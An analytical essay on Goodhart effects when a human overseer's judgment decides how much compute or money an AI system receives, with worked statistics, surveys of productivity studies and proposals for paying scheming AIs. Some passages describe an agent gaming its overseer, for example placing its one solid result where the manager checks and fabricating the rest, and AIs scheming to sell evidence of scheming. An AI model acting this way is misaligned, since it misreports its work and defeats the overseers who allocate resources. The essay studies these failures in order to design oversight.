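# Goodhart effects when human judgments of value decide an AI's access to resources

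## What it means to release resources to an AI on a human's judgment

A resource gate is a rule that releases compute, money, tools or authority to an AI system according to an evaluation of its work. Several writers on AI safety have proposed gates in which a human does the evaluation, so that a system gains more resources only after a person judges that it has been useful or trustworthy. That judgment is a measurement of the work's value, and a measurement often becomes less accurate once people attach rewards to it, a pattern economists and social scientists call Goodhart's law. The question for a resource gate is how far an AI, or the process that chooses among AIs, can raise the human's estimate of the value without raising the value itself.

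### A research agent and its GPU-hours

Suppose a company runs a research agent, an AI system that plans computer experiments, carries them out and writes up the results with little supervision. The experiments run on graphics processors, and the company measures their use in GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour). At the end of each month, the agent submits a report on its findings and a request for next month's hours. A research manager reads the report, judges how useful it is, and grants more or fewer hours accordingly.

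The manager is the overseer here, meaning the human, or the humans and their tools together, whose evaluation the gate uses. A script that reruns the agent's code is therefore part of the overseer. So is a second AI model that condenses a sixty-page report to one page for a busy reader, which means that the overseer has missed any flaw the summary omits.

The real value of the work, V, is the benefit it brings to the people it should serve, whether or not anyone notices. The judged value, J, is the value the overseer assigns to it at the gate. Suppose the March report describes a method for cutting the cost of training the company's models by 8 percent, and the manager scores it 8 out of 10. V is high if the saving is real and engineers adopt the method, but negative if the apparent saving comes from a bug in the baseline and engineers lose weeks to it. J is 8 in both cases, because the manager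 has to decide at the end of March and the bug may not surface until autumn.

The company spends resources on benefits it never receives when J exceeds V, and gives too little to work that deserved support when V exceeds J. The second error might well affect a careful negative result, which saves everyone from a dead end but is dull to read. Putting V and J on one scale is an idealisation, since usefulness has no unit, but much of the argument requires only that we can say one report was worth more than another.

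The release rule is the function that turns J into an amount of resources. The manager might grant 1,000 GPU-hours per point, or 10,000 hours for any score of 7 or above and none below that. The choice changes the incentives of anything that optimises for hours. Under the threshold rule, raising a score from 6.9 to 7.1 adds 10,000 hours and raising it from 8 to 9 adds none, while under the proportional rule every point adds 1,000 hours. Under both rules, V affects the grant only through J.

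### Rewards, permissions and prices

A gate resembles reinforcement learning, but the differences affect what can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts a model's internal weights so that outputs like those that earned high scores become more likely, and the model receives no resources. A gate leaves the weights unchanged but affects what the system can do next month, because a release of 10,000 GPU-hours lets it run more experiments. The same judgments can serve both purposes, and a company that already has the manager's scores will be tempted to train on them.

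A safety permission concerns an action that has not happened yet. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a demanding version. Before a consequential action, such as a large transaction or the firing of an employee, the AI must obtain approval from a human who understands the reasons, costs and benefits, even if it has to teach that person the background and quiz them on it. That human decides whether an action is acceptable, whereas the manager who releases resources decides what finished work was worth. Permission to use metered compute is not a reward for work either. *Crypto-fed Computation*, a forum proposal, would make computing cores require cryptographic keys, or draw "COMPUTE" tokens from a wallet, so that a controller can monitor and limit their activity. The controller rations that activity and need not judge its worth.

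Market prices also move resources towards whoever satisfies a judge. But a customer spends their own money, usually has to live with the purchase, and can go to a competitor next time. A price also reflects many such decisions. The research manager is the only buyer, spends the company's hours, and may never use the method in the report. Customers misjudge things too, but they tend to bear the consequences themselves, and sooner.

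### Three routes from a judgment to behaviour

The manager's scores can shape the agent's reports through training, selection and the agent's foresight. These routes require very different things of the agent.

Training is the most direct way for scores to shape the AI's reports. If the company feeds the scores to a learning algorithm, each update makes high-scoring kinds of report more likely. The model doesn't need a goal of getting GPU-hours or any representation of a manager, because the algorithm searches for reports that score well.

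Selection changes which reports get written even if nobody changes the agents' weights. The company might run ten agents with different prompts and tools, and each month replace the lowest-rated one with a slightly altered copy of the highest-rated. After a year, the surviving agents would write the reports that this manager likes, although no individual agent had changed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) counts this sort of evolutionary selection, where the survivors of one generation determine the likely members of the next, as a form of selection pressure. Selection also happens on a smaller scale within a single month when software generates twenty drafts of a report and submits the one with the best predicted score, which again doesn't require any agent to want anything.

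Foresight requires an agent that wants resources, whether for their own sake or as a means to something else, and that can work out what the manager will reward. An AI can "want" resources in this sense without having feelings. Transformer's article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* suggests a behavioural test, under which an AI wants whatever would meaningfully change its behaviour if it acquired it. In the same article, Alexa Pan, who studies bargaining with AI systems at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly says it is enough that an AI acts as though it can make deals.

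Training and selection need a record of past judgments and build up over months, while an agent with foresight can tailor its first report to the manager. Freezing the model's weights stops the training route but not the other two. The optimisation pressure on the gate is how strongly the three routes together favour high J, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect Goodhart effects to matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful.

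### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant the remark as a joke and based it on limited observation.

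The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target. *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, which is much closer to the research agent's case than monetary policy is. Assessors examined teaching, research and administration, and Strathern argued that the audit became an activity in its own right and endangered the work it examined.

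The effect is not always as strong as these two sentences predict. For gates, a Goodhart effect means that the link between a measure and its target weakens or reverses once someone or something optimises the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use a stricter definition that requires the statistical relationship to collapse. Weakening and reversal have very different consequences, and which occurs depends partly on how often the measure is wildly wrong, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows for a simple model.

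Manheim and Garrabrant start from a regulator who cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so uses a proxy M, allowing only states of the world where M reaches some threshold. The manager who grants hours for a score of 7 or more is such a regulator, with V as the goal and J as the proxy. They distinguish four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail.

In the regressional variant, whoever selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If the measure M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise, then when M is very high, G is predictably lower. The best-rated of forty reports, for instance, owes part of its rank to a lucky chart and a manager in a good mood. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian reasoning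 tells the manager how far to discount a high score. The two claims are compatible because the manager can lower expectations for top-rated reports in general without knowing which of them was lucky. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that ordinary error of this kind is beside the point of a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. That is a fair complaint about the name, but the hours are still released on the basis of J.

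The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons. The overseer may have learned a simplified relationship that fits only ordinary cases, or the process linking measure and goal may itself differ in the new range. Their example of the second is a wind gauge that becomes unreliable above the speeds it was designed for. In ordinary reports, more detail usually means more care, but a 400-page report can impress the manager with detail that no one can follow. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between extremal and regressional failure to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

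In the causal variant, the overseer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and value. This can happen even when the overseer correctly understood the earlier situation and had no uncertainty about it. The manager notices that useful reports tend to include a table of repeated experiments and orders such a table in every report, but the research does not improve. Sources differ on which cases count as causal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned training rewards, gives answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned reward may come to favour length, and selection on that reward then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a worsened regressional or extremal effect, because someone selects on a misunderstood correlation and does not intervene. A manager who merely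 prefers reports with tables may be as disappointed as one who orders them, but only the one who orders them could have avoided the problem by leaving the agent's format alone.

In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals causes the failure. The research agent might learn that the manager reruns only the first experiment in each report, put its one solid result there, and fabricate the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant separately treat cases where the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a story from colonial India in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their notation, an incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's original goal. A resource gate does this by design to any agent that wants GPU-hours, because it gives the agent a reason to raise J whatever its other goals are.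 According to the 2022 study of learned rewards, its experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects because its models were not capable enough to pursue such strategies, and its results might not extend to models that are.

The regressional and extremal variants require only selection pressure, and the causal variant requires only an overseer who intervenes. So a manager who is confident that the agent has no interest in GPU-hours can rule out at most the adversarial variant. Even ruling that out is a little hasty, because training or selection on J can favour fabricated results even if no agent planned to fabricate them.

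### Who has proposed paying AIs in resources

Most published proposals to tie an AI's resources to human approval would reward cooperation rather than useful research. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith reasons that an AI that does not share its developers' aims compares the best it could get by turning against them with the best it could get by behaving, and that developers can improve the second option. Compute is a natural reward because humans may not know what such an AI values, and resources help with almost any goal. "Limited control over a safe compute cluster" is one of the proposed rewards. The AI would receive the reward after verifiable cooperation, such as reporting its own or another AI's misalignment in a way that yields evidence humans can check independently. The developer would judge, either at the time or years later with better tools for examining an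 AI's motives. Carlsmith adds that granting resources can conflict with the effort to keep dangerous options out of an AI's reach, and thinks the approach most promising for weaker systems and for motives that modest amounts would satisfy.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a deal with schemers, which are, roughly, AIs that hide aims their developers would reject and act strategically to advance them. The deal is for schemers that arrive too early to have a substantial chance (over 1 percent) of taking control themselves. Such an AI would be paid for revealing how it is misaligned, ceasing to sabotage safety work, disclosing security flaws and giving good advice. The company would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests, and the AI and the foundation's trustees could spend it on computing power, among other things. The company would release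 part of the money once it could partly confirm that the AI was keeping the deal. Most of it would probably stay in escrow until later investigators could use stronger tools and the stored records to determine whether the AI had done so.

These schemes keep the structure of the gate, with resources still following J, but V now stands for real cooperation and J for cooperation as some judge perceives it. They are open to the same failures as the research agent's reports. Transformer describes a failure almost identical to the cobra bounty, in which an offer of $5,000 for every piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming could lead an AI to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The evidence would be genuine, but the payment would have produced more of the scheming that the payer hoped to get rid of.

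Whether payment makes an AI cooperate at all is a separate question, and the early evidence on it is thin. Transformer reports a test by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish in which the model Claude 3 Opus took a deal more than 75 percent of the time. But donations of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objections to an Anthropic employee.

Other work is closer to ordinary payment for services, such as contract models that pay agents in compute credits and systems in which agents must pay their own running costs. Forum writers have suggested using access to compute to enforce good conduct more generally. One suggestion is to give every person and business on a network an identity and a limit on how many requests their software may make, and to cut the limit when an AI acting for them breaks any of a short list of rules. Several AI models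 would bet on what a human judge would decide in each case. Human judges would decide a random share of cases, with serious cases more likely to be chosen, so that careless bets lose money. This scheme rewards good conduct rather than services, and it relies mostly on predictions of human judgment.

Another forum suggestion is to have a human-controlled service hold a very large stock of compute and let a rapidly improving AI use it only for aims compatible with human well-being. Software built around human moral judgments would question the AI about its goals and assess each request. A reader objected that this improves safety only if the service can tell safe plans from unsafe ones, when the AI submitting them may be hostile and at least as capable as a human. The reader added that if people could assess such plans accurately, they would probably not need the scheme.

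## Why a gate is limited by what its overseer can recognise

The reader's objection to the compute service applies, in a weaker form, to every resource gate. A gate can reward only those differences between pieces of work that its overseer detects. The argument runs in three steps:

1. The release rule takes judged value, J, as its only input.
2. Two pieces of work with the same J therefore earn the same resources.
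3. Some pieces of work with the same J differ in real value, V.

It follows that the gate gives an agent no reason to produce the better of two such pieces.

Step 1 is true by definition, since anything the manager takes into account when setting the grant counts as part of the judgment. Step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 is a factual claim, which would be false if the manager never misjudged anything. It holds here because the manager would give the research agent's March report an 8 whether the saving is genuine or comes from a bug in the baseline.

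A cleverer release rule doesn't help. Suppose that of every 100 reports scored 8, 70 save the company $100,000 each and 30 contain bugs that cost it $50,000 each. An 8 is then worth $55,000 on average. A company that has learned this can set the right average price for an 8, but it will still underpay 70 reports and overpay 30. In general, the variation in real value splits into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | J]) + E[Var(V | J)]

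The first term is the variation in average real value, V, from one score to another, and a good release rule can use all of it. The second is the variation in V among reports with the same score, which no release rule can act on. The gate can therefore reward at most the variation in the first term.

When sloppy work takes less compute than sound work, a gate whose overseer cannot tell them apart will often favour the sloppy work. Suppose a sound comparison takes 4,000 GPU-hours, a sloppy one takes 500, and both earn a score of 8. An agent that does sloppy comparisons then has 3,500 hours left for further reports. Selection would favour that agent, and an agent with foresight would see the advantage of working that way.

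The argument is about rewards, and an agent may do careful work for other reasons, as many people do under inattentive bosses. In that case the care comes from the agent's training or aims, and the gate contributes nothing to it.

### Tools, panels and caution

The manager can do more than read the report. Rerunning the agent's code would expose invented numbers, but it would miss the buggy baseline, because the rerun would contain the same bug. An engineer who rewrote the baseline from scratch would find the bug, and the two versions of the March report would then get different scores. The manager can also wait to see whether the saving materialises, though this takes longer. These checks raise the limit but don't remove it. The overseer includes the tools, so the argument now applies to the whole procedure of reading, rerunning and rewriting. It shows that every fallible procedure has a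 limit, but not how high any particular limit is.

Averaging the scores of more judges reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. If each judge's score is typically off by 3 points, and the errors are independent, the average of nine scores is typically off by 3/√9, or 1 point. But if every judge overrates polished reports by 2 points, the average does too, however many judges there are. When half the variance of each judge's error is common to all of them, nine judges reduce the typical error from 3 points to about 2.2, and no number of extra judges gets it below 2.1. Nine copies of one AI model probably share much of their error, as do nine managers who have all read the same one-page summary. Averaging also makes scores steadier, which makes it easier for an agent to learn what raises them, including polish.

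A cautious manager could withhold hours whenever the value of a report is in doubt. This helps if the manager's doubts are informative, because the gate then uses the manager's confidence in the estimate as well as the estimate itself. Withholding hours doesn't stop reports that are wrong but convincing. It also discourages novel work and careful negative results, which are often the hardest to be sure about, so the agent will tend to move to safe, familiar topics.

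The last objection is that the argument overrates gates because it treats the manager's accuracy as fixed. Suppose the company checks 100 of last year's reports and finds that the manager misjudged only two, both with the same subtle kind of baseline bug. Comparisons with that bug take little work and score well, so the agents that produce them win hours. If half of next year's reports contain the bug, the manager will misjudge half of them without having become any worse at spotting it. The 2 percent error rate reflected how rarely last year's agents made the mistake, and was almost no evidence of how well the manager could spot it. The manager's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on the work a gate selects for, even before allowing for top-rated reports that scored well by luck.

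### The dilemma

The forum reader who replied about the compute service argued, in effect, that overseers who can recognise a safe plan hardly need the bargain and that it does not protect those who cannot. The reader also thought that anyone who controlled enough compute to make the offer attractive would have better options, such as a long moratorium. The scheme's author largely conceded.

The first half of the dilemma has less force against the research agent. Recognising a good report is a different skill from writing one, though how much easier it is varies by field and is disputed. Even a company with perfect judgment would still have to divide its GPU-hours among ten agents, so it would want a gate to allocate them even if it needed no protection.

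The second half treats recognition as all or nothing, whereas real overseers catch some bad work and miss the rest. Suppose one submission in ten is bad, and the manager approves all the good ones and stops 80 percent of the bad ones. The gate then cuts bad work's share of the grants from 10 percent to about 2 percent. That improvement is worthwhile if a mistake wastes some GPU-hours, but it is far too little for the forum scheme, where a single release to a hostile AI might be irreversible and the AI can keep submitting plans. If each bad plan has an independent 20 percent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89 percent.

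An overseer's ability to spot errors also varies by task. The same manager might catch nearly every mislabelled chart, half of the flawed baselines, and almost no errors in a branch of mathematics that nobody at the company knows. It is therefore sensible to rely on the gate for some kinds of work and not for others. This resolves the dilemma only where overseers know which kind they are judging, and people sometimes misjudge their own competence.

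### Whose benefit, when, and compared with what

Value is hard to recognise partly because the people involved may disagree about whom the work should serve. A report on a flaw in a released product, for example, helps the product's users but embarrasses the manager's department. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem when it surveyed 349 technical workers about the value they got from AI tools. It defined value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable", and those three parties may have different interests. The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of salary to keep the tools for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model estimated the salaries, the answers varied widely, and employers get the benefit of employees' extra output.

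OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures judged value in compute, which is closer to what the gate allocates. The company's researchers said they would trade a median of 30 percent of their team's compute to keep advanced coding agents for three months. That is a high valuation, but the question was hypothetical and no team had to give up any compute.

Any fixed date for counting benefits also favours work that has produced them by then. The manager scores the March report at the end of March, when any saving is still a prediction. A negative result may bring its benefit two years later, when another team avoids a dead end, perhaps without ever learning why.

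The hardest part is usually the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. METR's survey gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, so the time saving looks enormous. But the researcher would not have built it by hand, because it wasn't important to the project. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish three quantities that people tend to confuse: the speed-up on tasks a person would have done without AI, the speed-up on tasks the person does with AI, and the gain in value, which generally lies between the two. They call a task a "Cadillac task" when the speed-up on tasks done with AI greatly exceeds the gain in value.

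The differences can be large. METR (2026) works through an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for a task by 80 percent, making it five times as fast. A standard formula multiplies the logarithm of the speed-up by the affected tasks' share of the work, here about 0.11, and gives a gain in output of only about 17 percent. METR thinks even that is probably too high. The research agent's claim that its March work "would have taken a team six months" may be true, but the manager can learn little about V from it. The manager needs to know what the same GPU-hours would have produced with another agent or on another project.

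### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have long studied buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the style of a dress, from those the buyer discovers only in use, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. The corresponding goods are usually called search goods and experience goods. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot readily judge even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient recovers without knowing whether the appendix was diseased.

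A faster program is close to a search good, since the manager can time it before granting anything. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) relies on this in a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Timing a fixed task makes the comparison well defined, but it doesn't show whether anybody needed a faster script.

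A tool that schedules the company's experiments is an experience good, meaning that people can judge it by using it. The manager cannot tell much from the code, but after a month the engineers will know whether their jobs still get stuck. One contributor to a forum discussion of AI rewards gave the example of an umbrella, which people can judge by whether it keeps them dry, even if they don't know how to make one. The same contributor thought this sort of judgment would fail for AI alignment research, where the AI would learn to produce whatever convinces people, and took the long-running disagreements among alignment researchers as evidence that wrong arguments can be convincing.

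That research is mostly a credence good, and so is a report that an agent has searched a system for security flaws and found none. If nothing goes wrong in the following year, the search may have been thorough, or perhaps no one attacked. Darby and Karni were especially interested in sellers who both diagnose a problem and sell the remedy, like a mechanic who inspects a car and then repairs it. The research agent is in this position every month, because it tells the manager how many more GPU-hours a question needs and is also the one that receives them.

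Most real work mixes the three. When the March report arrives, the manager can check whether it states its method clearly. The engineers will find out whether the method is practical when they use it, but nobody may ever find out whether it makes the trained models slightly worse at rare tasks. The category also depends on the buyer, since an expert can inspect what a layperson has to take on trust.

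### How well people judge what AI does for them

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI saves developers time and whether they can judge this from experience. The trial paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not switch to tasks that suit AI.

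The developers in the trial expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The trial's organisers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for predictions. On average, the economists expected a time saving of 39 percent and the machine-learning experts 38 percent. Averaging all 88 predictions would not have removed this shared bias, because the result would still have been a large time saving.

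The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They misjudged the difference between working with AI and working without it, which none of them could observe because each task was done only once. For that comparison, speed was more like a credence good than an experience good. If this carries over to gates, a manager may be better at ranking the month's reports than at estimating what the company would have got without the agent.

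Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown. The developers knew their projects unusually well, the tools were those of early 2025, and speed is only one part of value. The developers also reported their own working times, although screen recordings provided a check. The 39-point gap between the developers' belief and the measured result matters more for gates than the slowdown does. The trial did not reward the AI for the developers' good opinion, so a gate that did would have started with an error of this size.

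The more people value a tool, the harder its value is to measure, because fewer of them will work without it for comparison. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its measurement. Its second study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newcomers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made it harder to attract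 people who would work without the tools.

The remaining evidence is self-reports, which METR collected in a survey of technical workers between February and April 2026. The median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times on three differently worded questions about value, and 3 times on the question about speed. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, a month in which the trial measured a slowdown, though in different people. METR's own staff, who know the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR used a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part.

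METR suggests companies ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the workers themselves, because managers and researchers may be less biased and better informed. That is plausible but unproven, and the 88 outside experts in the trial give some reason to doubt it.

Assessors with far better access have trouble too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on internal evidence that few outsiders see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations significantly uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi says METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to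 3 times). He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Experts can evidently underestimate AI as well as overestimate it, and a gate run by experts who underestimate it would deny resources to good work.

### From lines of code to software that people use

An overseer who distrusts impressions may prefer to count something, but the result depends heavily on what is counted, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three, from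 the smallest unit of work to the largest.

| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who granted GPU-hours in proportion to lines of code would have granted 17 times as many for 30 percent more releases. The number of releases doesn't measure value either. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The share of apps that hardly anyone uses has gone up. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations, that the extra apps are poor or that users need time to find them, but cannot tell from their data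 which is right. If users do need time, an overseer who judged the apps after three months would be judging too soon.

The study is observational, its only evidence of quality is ratings and downloads, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It is also not evidence of a Goodhart effect, because it did not examine developers paid by the line of code. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as review. So the gap between activity and use was already wide without an incentive to inflate activity.

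The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is what an overseer would have to check.

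In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, but the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Code reviewers, who are the overseers here, had more to read. They took longer, wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The research manager will face the same problem if more GPU-hours mean more reports, because the time available to judge each report will shrink as the grants grow.

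## Why the highest-rated work disappoints even when nobody cheats

More reports leave the manager less time for each one but more to choose from. Suppose the company's agents submit 100 research proposals, and the manager gives GPU-hours to the one with the highest rating. No agent has tailored its proposal to the manager, and the manager is as likely to overrate a proposal as to underrate it. On average, the winner will still be worth less than its rating, because picking the highest rating favors proposals the manager overrated. This is called the regressional effect.

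### The best of a hundred proposals

Let J = V + E, where E is the manager's error. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so that an average proposal has a value of 0. The expected real value of a proposal with rating J is then

E[V | J] = J · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

To derive this, call the fraction k. V and kJ both have covariance Var(V) with J, so V − kJ is uncorrelated with J. Because V − kJ and J are jointly normal, they are also independent. V − kJ therefore averages zero at every rating, so V averages kJ.

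The values here are in standard deviations of V. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so a perfect judge would pick a proposal worth about 2.5. If the rating error also has a standard deviation of 1, the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, and the top rating averages about 3.5. Half of that comes from V, so the winner is worth about 1.8. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the top rating averages 7.9, but only a tenth of that comes from V, so the winner is worth about 0.8.

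| Proposals | Standard deviation of the error | Rating of the winner | Real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

The least accurate manager funds the proposal with the highest rating, so a company that compared managers by the ratings of the work they fund would prefer the wrong one. In this example, reducing a manager's error also raises the winner's real value more than adding proposals does. For a manager with an error of 3, going from 100 proposals to 10,000 raises that value from 0.8 to 1.2, while halving the error raises it to 1.4 with the original 100. Every winner in the table is still better than an average proposal, so the gate does some good.

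Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value and take that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum's encyclopaedia entry, reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the paper's simulated figures but kept the qualitative finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. A manager should therefore expect the most disappointment when choosing among proposals of nearly equal value.

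The remedy is to multiply each rating by k before acting on it. According to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a more general version, hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If the manager's errors are equally large for all proposals, the discount leaves the ranking unchanged, and the company funds the same proposal but with a more realistic expectation of its value. The discount still matters under a release rule that grants hours in proportion to the rating, because without it the company would grant hours for 3.5 units and receive 1.8.

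The ranking can change when some proposals are harder to judge than others. Suppose a proposal on a familiar topic has a rating of 2.5 with an error of 0.5, and one on an unfamiliar topic has a rating of 4 with an error of 2. If the real values on both topics have a standard deviation of 1, the discounted ratings are 2.0 and 0.8, so the familiar proposal ranks higher. But real value may vary more on unfamiliar topics. If its standard deviation there is 3, the second proposal's discounted rating is 2.8 and it ranks higher. The manager needs to know how much the real value of the work varies as well as how large the errors are.

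### When a few ratings are wildly wrong

Under the normal model, a higher rating always means a higher expected value, but this result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high rating usually comes from a single enormous error, because that is more likely than an excellent proposal combined with a fairly large error.

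The next table compares two managers whose errors both have a standard deviation of 1.73. V again has a standard deviation of 1. One manager's errors are normally distributed. The other's follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution in which most errors are small and a few are huge.

| Rating J | Expected real value, normal errors | Expected real value, heavy-tailed errors |
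|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The manager with heavy-tailed errors judges ordinary proposals better than the one with normal errors. Above a rating of about 3, though, a proposal's expected value falls as its rating rises, and for very high ratings it is roughly 4 divided by the rating. Ratings of 10 or 20 practically never occur with normal errors, but they do occur with heavy-tailed ones. The highest-rated of 10,000 proposals would then typically have a rating of about 25 and be worth less than 0.2, compared with about 1.9 if the errors were normal.

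Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result for selection above a threshold. They assume that V has a finite mean and that the error is independent of V and subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. Under these assumptions, the average real value of the proposals above the threshold approaches the average of all proposals as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, although it means only that selection achieves nothing. They also proved that if V has no upper limit and the error is independent of V and has a tail thinner than any exponential, as normal errors do, the average real value above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises.

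In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-rated options. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and strong when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. They mostly study real values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the expected real value rises and then levels off if the errors are exponentially distributed. With power-law errors, whose frequency falls like a power of their size, it rises, drops sharply and ends at the average for unselected options. This happens in their plotted example even though the standard deviation of the error is only 1/256 that of the real values.

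A high overall correlation therefore does little to protect against errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective a decision-maker can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it is unwise to select fewer than the top 49 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent, as the manager does with 100 proposals, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule applies when true values are bounded and errors follow a power law, and it would be far too pessimistic for a manager whose errors are normally distributed.

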